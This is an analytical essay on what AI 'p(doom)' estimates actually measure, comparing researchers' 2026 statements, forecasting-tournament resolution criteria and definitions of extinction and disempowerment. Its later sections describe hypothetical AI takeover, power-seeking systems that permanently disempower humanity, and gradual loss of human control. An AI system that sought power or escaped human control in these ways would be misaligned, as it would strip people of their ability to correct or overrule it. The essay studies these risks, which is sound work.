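# Whether biological extinction is the right measure of AI risk when change is rapid

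## What people mean when they give a probability of AI doom

Many researchers think artificial intelligence could end in disaster for humanity, and some estimate the probability, usually called p(doom). Tim Tyler, a programmer, was probably the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The term spread well beyond the forum in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has never had a fixed definition. Some people mean literal human extinction, as Scribner explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

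### The September 2026 statements

These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything and can improve itself further. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that he considers the companies' safety work real but inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that he thinks private firms should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

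Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), replied the same night. He agreed that "AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. He considers the risk from existing models low, as Maxwell noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), and worries instead about later systems that improve themselves. Hubinger's post describes a definite event, the death of every human, but his figure is only a lower bound on one person's judgement, and Anthropic did not offer it as a company forecast. It also does not fully support Coxon, who gave no probability and whose deadline falls years earlier.

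The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and its safety committee. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, and warns that "most people could die" if that happens. He is much more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths, and neither amounts to extinction. A footnote puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. The footnote is attached to a sentence about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so the percentages are most naturally read as the chance of losing control, with the deaths a further possibility.

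Within about a day, the public had heard three different claims: that everyone might die, that people might permanently lose control, and that most people might die. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would be the worst event in history but not extinction, because 80 million people would survive, about as many as live in Germany. A permanent loss of control might kill nobody, though people dispute how likely that is.

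Getting from Christiano's figures to one that could sit beside Hubinger's takes an extra number, which his statement does not contain:

P(extinction) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction, given loss of control) + P(control kept) × P(extinction, given control kept)

If half of all losses of control end in the death of everyone, Christiano's 15% contributes 7.5 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If only one in twenty ends that way, it contributes 0.75 points. Two researchers can therefore agree about the chance of losing control and differ tenfold about extinction, or agree about extinction and differ about losing control. Extinction could also happen without a loss of control, because people who keep full control of their AI systems could still use them to make a weapon that kills everyone.

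Reporters mostly failed to distinguish between the claims. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presented Christiano's remarks on loss of control as support for Coxon's warning. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, had written that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets cover outcomes other than extinction, but The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* omitted them. Reports sometimes weakened a claim instead, as when Fortune (2026) turned Coxon's "kill us all" into a threat to human life. Axios listed different kinds of estimate under the single heading of p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Anthropic's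 chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without mass deaths.

A few people distinguished extinction from other bad outcomes. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he had no probability for "literal extinction" but saw a number of ways AI could go poorly for humanity.

Even if these probabilities are rough, it matters which event each one refers to. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Two wild guesses about the same event can still show a meaningful disagreement, but when the events differ, it is hard to tell whether the guessers disagree at all.

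*Varieties of doom* argues that the word "doom" mixes at least seven outcomes, which is why its author, who used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private, decided to stop giving one in public. In one outcome, machines become better company than people. In another, states find it cheaper to invest in machine labour than in human labour, birth rates keep falling and no government has a reason to step in. A third is the familiar war with a successor species. Some defend the shorthand as a quick way to find out whether a person takes the risk seriously, and it probably works for that purpose, but it causes trouble when someone derives a policy from it. The essay gives the example of a person in 1900 who puts the chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect at 20%. That estimate would not commit the person to a ban on industrial machinery, because the right response depends on what the disaster is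 and how it would happen. This seems right, and it applies to AI too, since measures against a violent takeover would do little for a population that is shrinking because it is no longer needed.

### Christiano in Toronto

Two months after joining the board, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto that Hinton hosts. He began on 9 November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. He then explained, in a passage printed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), that in a takeover AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

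That definition is about power, so it can apply even if nobody dies. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable. Even if everyone lived, he said, a takeover would be roughly the end of human self-determination. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" over three years if developers go as fast as they can, and hoped that governments would intervene to lower it.

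Much of the coverage led with death. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, came from another line in the lecture, in which Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The quotation is genuine, but it doesn't imply that most of them would die that way. AI could be more likely to kill a person than heart disease, cancer or any other single cause, and most of the audience could still die of something else. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted a chance of "maybe 20 percent" within a year that AI disrupts a person's normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage. That event is broader still, since it would include a person whose city loses power for months because of a rogue system.

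A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk that AI systems take over or disempower humanity within six to twelve months. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

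| Statement | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Marks, September | Human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Could be the next few years | None |
| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, Toronto | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |
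| Christiano, podcast | AI takeover or disempowerment | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Even Christiano's figures are hard to compare. His one-year estimate seems to have more than doubled between September and November. Part of that is surely a change of mind, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. But the wording of the event had also changed, from loss of control to takeover or disempowerment. The jump from 15% to a coin flip is partly due to the coin flip's assumption that nobody slows down, whereas the September figure was his overall estimate and already accounted for any slowdown he expected.

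### The terms

Biological extinction, the outcome in Hubinger's post, means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the long-term potential of humanity or its descendants. Extinction is one kind, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever end would be another.

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. Loss of control is broader and covers any situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Every takeover involves a loss of control, but people could also lose control of systems that never seized power, for instance because governments and companies depended on them too heavily to switch them off. A loss of control can in principle be temporary, and Christiano's word "irreversible" excludes such cases.

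Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses its influence over the future for good, whether or not people stay alive. Under this definition, extinction is one form of it, so a person's probability of permanent disempowerment should be at least as high as their probability of extinction over the same period, and it can be far higher.

Other terms describe how much changes and how fast. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. A technological singularity is a period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee or follow. People usually explain a singularity as something an intelligence explosion would cause, but a person can expect transformative AI without expecting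 either.

In Christiano's account, once AI systems can do all of the research that improves AI, every gain in training methods adds to the number and quality of automated researchers, which then find the next gain. Diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power would slow this feedback. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback might outweigh these limits. In that case, he writes, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks full automation could easily be from several months to several years away.

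### Which event, and whether it is the right one

Two questions recur below: which event a probability of doom describes, and whether that is the event people should care about. Coxon and Hubinger answered the first plainly, as did Christiano in Toronto, but most people who give a p(doom) do not. The second is harder, because even a clearly defined probability can be about the wrong event.

Fast change makes both questions more pressing. If machines displaced people over two centuries, the loss of jobs, of political authority and perhaps of lives would come at different times, and later generations could see which of these had happened and respond. An intelligence explosion might compress the decisive changes into months, and a forecast's deadline would then matter a great deal. If AI systems took over in 2029 and the last humans died in 2035 because nobody had kept the planet habitable for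 them, Hubinger's ten-year window would include the extinction. A forecast of extinction by the end of the decade would not include it, even though nobody could prevent it by then.

Rapid change could also leave people alive but irrelevant. *Varieties of doom* compares this outcome to what happened to American horses. There were about 26.5 million of them around 1920, when motor vehicles were taking over their work, and 6.7 million in 2023. The species was never near extinction, but horses stopped mattering to how anything got done, and most of those that might have existed were never born. If humanity went through a similar change, a measure that counted only extinction would miss the harm.

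Rapid change could also alter what people are. An upload is a working copy of a person's mind run on a computer. Nobody can make one today, but an intelligence explosion might compress centuries of research into a few years, and some people would want to be copied. Suppose that nearly everyone eventually chose this and that the last biological human then died of old age. A forecaster who counted living members of *Homo sapiens* would have to record an extinction, though the uploads might well disagree that humanity had died out.

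## How a question about human extinction is built

Forecasters write resolution criteria in advance, which are rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For a question about AI and extinction, they have to choose who counts as human, how few survivors count as extinction, by what date it must happen, and what it takes for AI to have caused it. Changing any one of these choices can change the answer for the same events.

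Some of the most careful criteria come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast various disasters and tried to persuade one another. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 80 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 were experts. In spring 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, includes the follow-up's criteria in full.

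### Who counts as human

The simplest rule is biological extinction, the test biologists apply to the dodo. In *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on what that word covers, Finneron-Burns grants that the rule makes it easy to tell when people have gone extinct, but doubts that it captures what most people care about.

A species can also end by turning into another, which is called phyletic extinction. Suppose parents edit their children's genes, a little more in each generation. Each generation could still have children with the one before it, and nobody would call parent and child different species. But after enough generations, people might be unable to have children with the people of today, and biologists comparing the two would probably give them different names. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, although nobody had died early and nobody could identify its last member. Natural evolution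 usually takes a very long time to produce such a change, but deliberate engineering might not.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on the ethics of extinction, distinguishes several other types of extinction. Demographic extinction happens when the population falls to zero, which could in principle be temporary if machines later grew new people from stored DNA. Terminal extinction happens when our species disappears and never returns. Final extinction also requires that our species leave no successor, meaning a non-human or modified being that takes humanity's place as the main agent in the world. In normative extinction, humanity has successors, but they lack something important, such as consciousness.

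The difference between terminal and final extinction matters a great deal for AI, though hardly at all for an asteroid, which would leave nobody to take over. If AI systems killed everyone and went on to run the planet, the extinction would be terminal, but on a plain reading of "successor" it wouldn't be final. A forecaster asked about final extinction could therefore leave out the scenario that Coxon and Hubinger were warning about. Even Torres uses the labels inconsistently. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres used "terminal extinction" for a case in which humanity leaves no successors, which is what "final" means in the scheme above.

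Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists count successors as part of humanity, and some add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. On this broad definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear within decades without human extinction. Two people can then both say they oppose extinction even if one wants to preserve the species and the other would be happy to see it replaced.

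Finneron-Burns also considers the possibility that humanity is defined by what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and discovering things. In one of the paper's thought experiments, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so humanity arguably ends even though the species survives. By the same logic, humanity could continue without any humans. This definition may be closer to what people value, but it would make a poor resolution criterion because somebody would have to decide how much reasoning and art is enough.

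The follow-up's organizers stayed closer to biology. Under their criteria, a human is a biological creature who passes any one of three tests:

- **Ancestry:** an unbroken chain of live births leads back to people who were alive in 2022.
- **Breeding:** the creature could have viable offspring with a person from 2022.
- **Classification:** at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*.

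Because passing one test is enough, the definition can include heavily modified people. A woman's great-grandchildren could have gills and still pass the ancestry test, regardless of the professors' judgment. Phyletic extinction therefore doesn't count as extinction as long as each generation gives birth to the next. This matters because another part of the criteria covers a million years, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and ordinary evolution could otherwise be mistaken for a catastrophe.

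Uploads fail all three tests because they aren't biological. The organizers nevertheless made an exception for them, saying that no existential catastrophe has happened if all humans *choose* to become digital entities. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, a commenter on one extinction market concluded that it would resolve to yes if everybody uploaded, because its criteria specify biological humans.

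Neither ruling helps much with people who change gradually. Suppose a man replaces his failing neurons with artificial ones over thirty years. At some point he stops being a biological creature, but the criteria contain no cut-off. Some of the sceptics in the follow-up thought that humans and AI might "gradually merge" in a way that fitted none of the questions cleanly. Another of the project's questions was when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked how to count people who slowly turned themselves into AI, or who carefully chose AI successors to control their resources.

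### How few survivors count as extinction

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. The organizers called this event "extinction" for short, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* noted that it did not require everyone to die.

There is a reasonable case for setting the threshold at 5,000, because a very small population lacks the genetic diversity to last. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the minimum viable population may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000. The essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* gives a best guess that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. If that is right, a population below 5,000 would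 probably die out, and a forecaster loses little accuracy by counting it as extinct already.

But the essay's guess is about people who have to fend for themselves after a collapse. AI systems that wanted to keep 4,000 people alive in a reserve, with good medicine and managed breeding, could probably do so indefinitely, yet humanity would be extinct under the tournament's wording. If the survivors were instead 10,000 people whom a virus had made sterile, humanity would not count as extinct, although they would certainly be the last generation. Finneron-Burns gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can survive and have children but can't rebuild the population. Their survival is a reason to say that extinction hasn't occurred, but Finneron-Burns doubts that it would comfort anyone who worries about existential risk.

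For the follow-up, the organizers used "existential catastrophe" as the main outcome, defined as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if, for a million years starting before 2100, world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stays below 1 million. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economic condition means a loss of roughly 99%.

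The required duration makes the threshold of 1 million people very demanding, even though it sounds much easier to meet than one of 5,000. If the population fell to 4,000 in 2095 and recovered to several million by the year 3000, this would count as extinction under the tournament's wording but not as an existential catastrophe under the follow-up's. If the population settled at 500,000 and stayed there for a million years, it would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. The tournament also had a separate question about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. That time limit excludes a great deal, including the Black Death, which Astral Codex Ten noted killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades.

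These criteria are far from the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, which is the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar calls the philosopher Toby Ord's wording of that definition strictly broader than the tournament's version of extinction, and it would also cover the unending dictatorship mentioned earlier. But it is hard to tell when such a loss has happened. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the best way to understand a loss of potential makes it theoretically equivalent to a loss of expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. A judge would then have to estimate how good the future would probably have been without the event and how good it will probably be now. Two honest judges could disagree completely about the dictatorship, even if they would soon agree on whether 5,000 people are alive.

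That is probably the main reason the organizers preferred numbers, but they also wanted a reference point for public debate. In Rodriguez and Harris' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, compared the forecasts to the regular surveys in which economists predict inflation, and said policy disagreements are harder to discuss without a set of probabilities to start from. The worried side seems to have accepted the narrower outcome too. A co-author of the follow-up wrote, in a comment collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, that the team had considered various definitions and got agreement from some key "concerned" people.

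Checkable criteria for extinction seem odd when nobody would be left to check them, and the million-year condition makes them odder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, all of them short-term. The organizers knew they couldn't wait for the long-term outcomes, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other forecasters will say. Exact wording matters here because, if each forecaster has a different event in mind, predicting the others' answers partly means guessing what they think the words mean. A threshold of 5,000 reduces that problem even if nobody ever counts the survivors. The institute wasn't consistent about this, since a survey after the tournament didn't define extinction.

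### By what date

The tournament's deadlines were 2030, 2050 and 2100. Ord's estimates cover the century to 2120. In the follow-up, participants also considered a wider set of bad outcomes by 2200 and by 3023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) runs to the end of the century, and another question runs to 2300.

The answer to a question with a calendar deadline depends on both how soon AI systems take power and how long people survive afterwards. A forecaster who wants to know only how long people survive can instead set the deadline a fixed number of years after the takeover. If the takeover happens in 2045, a deadline of 2100 leaves 55 years for extinction to follow, whereas a deadline 100 years after the takeover falls in 2145.

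If the AI systems kill everyone within a year, the answer is the same under all three deadlines. The answer depends on the deadline when people disappear slowly. Suppose nobody is killed but no more children are born after 2045. In 2100 the youngest people would be about 55, and billions could still be alive. By 2145 everyone left would be about 100 or older, but if people lived as long as they do now, far more than 5,000 of them would probably still be alive. Only the 300-year deadline would include this extinction, even though it would have been certain from the day births stopped.

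A milder fall in births defeats even that deadline. If women have about one child each, every generation is roughly half the size of the one before. With 8 billion people at the start and 30 years to a generation, the population after *t* years is approximately:

N(t) = 8 billion × (1/2)^(t/30)

After 300 years, or ten halvings, about 8 million people remain. The population drops below 5,000 only after 21 generations, or about 630 years. Nobody would expect birth rates to stay constant for that long, but the calculation shows that a question with a deadline in this century can reveal little about a slow decline.

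Longer deadlines have drawbacks too. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on how well people forecast comes from geopolitical questions that run for two years or less. Three centuries also allow time for wars, plagues and political changes that have little to do with the original takeover.

Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) avoids part of the problem because it separates the timing of extinction from its likelihood. Forecasters take the extinction as given and estimate the year in which the last human dies. Their median was 2045, and they put about a quarter of the probability after 2089. So most of them were imagining a fairly quick extinction, which a 2100 deadline would cover. The deadline matters more to someone who expects a slow one.

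### What counts as caused by AI

The title of jzima's question doesn't specify a cause, so extinction by an asteroid would count the same as extinction by a rogue AI. Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses the tournament's threshold and specifies AI as the cause, but "cause" can mean many things.

The follow-up's organizers used a counterfactual test, under which AI causes an existential catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI technology after 2022. The researchers would come from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, with half working on global health and wellbeing and half on long-run risks. The organizers gave examples of the same test for a question about smaller disasters. A terrorist using AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon would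 count, but AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without them.

This covers much more than AI systems attacking people. If two governments fought a nuclear war over who would build superintelligence first, and nobody survived, AI would have caused the extinction even though no system had misbehaved. Counting such cases may be right for someone who wants to know how dangerous the technology is overall, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether alignment research is working. In a separate survey, the organizers did split extinction into cases where people use AI to cause it, AI causes it intentionally, or AI causes it by accident.

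Falling birth rates are the hardest case for the test. As Torres notes, a population eventually disappears if fertility stays below replacement level, even if people keep having some children. Fertility was already that low in many countries before 2022. Suppose AI companions and the loss of paid work push it lower still, and humanity dies out in 2700 instead of 3200. Some panellists would blame AI, while others would say that the extinction would have happened anyway and AI only brought it forward. With a threshold of 80%, a fifth of the panel could block a finding that AI was the cause. A fixed deadline makes the test clearer, because the panel only has to decide whether humanity would have died out *by that date* without AI.

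It also matters whether people chose what happened. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. A headcount of survivors measures only the state, so it can't distinguish a massacre from a world in which people freely decided to have no children. The follow-up's exception for uploading depends on the process, since it applies only if people chose to be uploaded. But consent alone isn't enough, and the criteria would still count it as extinction if everyone freely chose to remain childless because they preferred the company of machines. The organizers apparently thought that people who chose to be uploaded would continue humanity in some way, which is close to the broad definition the organizers had ruled out with their three tests.

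The question doesn't define "choose". Under rapid change, people might upload because employers had stopped hiring anyone who thinks at biological speed, or because nobody was maintaining the hospitals any more. Nobody would have forced them, but many would not have uploaded if they could still have found work and medical care.

### When nearly everyone has uploaded

Suppose that by 2090 nearly everyone has freely chosen to upload, using technology that came out of research AI systems did in the 2040s. Nobody has seized power, and the uploads are content and run a large economy. The 3,000 remaining biological humans are healthy and don't want to be copied. In one version they go on having children, and in the other they have none and the last of them dies in 2099.

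| Rule | 3,000 people left in 2090 | Last one dead in 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| No living *Homo sapiens* remain | Not extinct | Extinct |
| Tournament: population below 5,000 by 2100 | Extinct, if uploads don't count as population | Extinct, on the same condition |
| Follow-up: extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Collapse, if biological humans stay below 1 million for a million years | Extinct, unless the panel applies the exception |
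| Successors count as humanity | Not extinct | Not extinct |

In Torres's terms, the death of the last biological human in 2099 would be a terminal extinction if the species never returned. It would not be a final extinction if the uploads count as successors. If the uploads were not conscious, it would also be a normative extinction, but no one could tell that from a headcount.

The deadline also changes the answers. If nothing has happened by 2050, the tournament's question for that year resolves to no. Deadlines set 100 and 300 years after an AI takeover would never arrive if there was no takeover.

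The follow-up's panel would probably agree that none of this would have happened without AI developments after 2022, a counterfactual test that doesn't depend on whether AI did anything wrong. A forecaster thinking of the Metaculus question about an "AI catastrophe" would more likely say that the case doesn't count, since almost everybody got what they wanted.

As worded, the follow-up's exception applies only if *all* humans choose to become digital, so it doesn't cover this case, in which 3,000 people declined. Read literally, the criteria count no catastrophe if everyone uploads in 2090, but an existential catastrophe caused by AI if one person refuses and dies of old age in 2099. Surely nobody intended that. The organizers left edge cases under this clause to a panel of researchers, so a forecaster who wanted to be exact in 2023 would have had to guess how the panel would rule.

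## How disempowerment is defined, and which outcomes it adds

A count of living people doesn't show who is in charge. Suppose eight billion healthy people live in a rich world where AI systems make every important decision and nobody can overrule them. This would not count as extinction under the tournament's question or as collapse under the follow-up's. Yet many researchers would say that the disaster they worry about had happened, because they define it by who holds power. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, for instance, treats extinction as just one example of permanent disempowerment. But definitions of disempowerment differ over who has to lose power, how they lose it, and whether it matters that they agreed to it.

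### Disempowerment by power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that six things will all happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. First, it becomes possible to build such systems. Second, people have strong reasons to build them. Third, safe versions are much harder to build than versions that merely look good enough to use. Fourth, some of the systems in use seek power in ways nobody intended, doing roughly $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Sixth, that disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

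This definition excludes several cases that people also call disempowerment. A takeover that people later reverse doesn't count because it isn't permanent, and a dictator with obedient AI systems doesn't count because the AI isn't seeking power for itself. A deliberate handover doesn't count either. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be the right path for humanity, if people choose it knowingly.

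In other ways, the definition is broad. It doesn't require one AI system to rule the world, since many competing systems could together exclude people from power. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules them. Nobody has to die, since AI systems could gain most of their power peacefully, by selling things people want. The definition doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, although faster progress would give people less time to notice and correct failures.

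Carlsmith estimated the probability that people lose power separately from the probability that this would be a catastrophe. His estimates for the steps up to and including disempowerment multiply to about 5.4%. He was 95% confident that disempowerment would be catastrophic, which lowers the total to about 5.1%. (In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) He said he hadn't thought much about the 95%. The other 5% is for the chance that the AI systems would make something good of the future, perhaps because very intelligent minds tend to arrive at similar goals, or because the systems were conscious and happy. Someone who found that likely could accept his account of how people lose power and still deny that it would be an existential catastrophe.

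### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which each system may do roughly what its owner asks, while people as a whole end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The process starts with ordinary business decisions. If AI systems choose suppliers and investments better and faster than managers do, a firm that insists on human approval will lose to one that doesn't. A firm can also copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, without the years of training a person needs or a minimum wage. Expectations speed this up, because a student who thinks AI will take over a profession has less reason to train for it. That leaves fewer people able to do the work, which makes automation more attractive. Earlier machines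 took over narrow tasks, so people could move into other work, but AI may be better at that work too.

Firms and governments then depend less on people. Workers have received around 60% of US output for more than a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of it, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If wages disappear, that stops being true. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

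People have little leverage when they aren't needed. Strikes work because employers can't easily do without the strikers, and boycotts work because companies need their customers' money. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that automated weapons might remove. Elections could continue, but politicians who relied on AI systems to draft and explain laws might have little left to decide. Culture could lose a similar check. Until now, even a very harmful ideology has needed enough living followers to pass it on, which limited the damage it could do. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could spread the ideology themselves.

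In the last step, the loss becomes irreversible. Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the state they rely on no longer needs them. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. And if people eventually want their power back, they will have lost the strikes, taxes and threat of revolt they could have used to regain it.

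This argument is based on incentives, and it is untested because no society has yet run without human labour. Oil states are only partial evidence. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, but it still needs its citizens' labour for nearly everything else.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a thousandfold, the human share of it would fall from nearly everything to 0.2%, and most activity would serve purposes unrelated to people. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them. Entertainment might still be cheap even then. Rising prosperity would be a poor guide to whether people will stay well off. In one simplified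 model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Extinction could follow disempowerment, because human life takes a lot of land and energy that something else might use. One of the paper's co-authors, Krueger (2026), thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity will be completely disempowered and go extinct, whether suddenly or gradually. Even the gradual route could be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that chance, 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

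### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a distinction that sounds much like the one between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Under the decisive hypothesis, advanced AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes "unrecoverable collapse".

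Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake video and targeted propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they see, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and because nobody trusts anybody, governments can't organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world can't recover from all these troubles at once, though it might have recovered from any one of them.

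The two hypotheses concern how a catastrophe comes about. Both can end in extinction or collapse, so a forecaster who cares only about the outcome doesn't need to distinguish between them. Gradual disempowerment differs from both because institutions can keep working, perhaps better than ever, while people lose influence over them. A collapse like the one in 2040 would meet the follow-up's criteria if it kept the world poor or nearly empty for long enough, but a thriving economy run by AI would meet them only if it also left very few people alive.

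Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, which is one reason to doubt the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become a global one. That is a good reason to think a collapse would be worldwide, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, which may be sensible policy but doesn't make the risk easier to estimate.

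### Objections to the gradual account

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if human wages disappear, the income from AI would go by default to the human shareholders who own it. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half, and competition might push those wages down to subsistence, because anyone with computing power can make more AI workers. Most people could still lose their influence, but honest AI systems would warn the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies before those people lost control. The essay guesses that, if AI systems are reliably aligned, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

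Wealthy people don't always keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The landowners lost that power to other people, so the example doesn't show that AI systems would gain it.

The disagreement is easier to see in a simple model of competition. Suppose two companies compete, and only the one with more power at the end of the week survives. One tells its AI systems to gain as much power as they can. The other tells them the same, on condition that its managers stay in charge. If that condition reduces the power its systems gain at all, the first company wins, and no human is left in charge. An optimist would answer that obedient AI systems can compete just as hard for the cautious company and let its managers decide later how to use the power they gain. The outcome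 depends largely on whether keeping humans in control sets a company back once or permanently. A company might survive a month's delay to make its systems trustworthy, but it probably wouldn't survive a permanent disadvantage.

Whether or not the objection is right, it exposes a gap in the definitions. If twelve people owned everything, the other eight billion had no say, and the AI systems obeyed the twelve, that world would not count as disempowerment under Carlsmith's wording. It is also unclear whether "humanity" would have lost its influence, since twelve humans would still have all of it.

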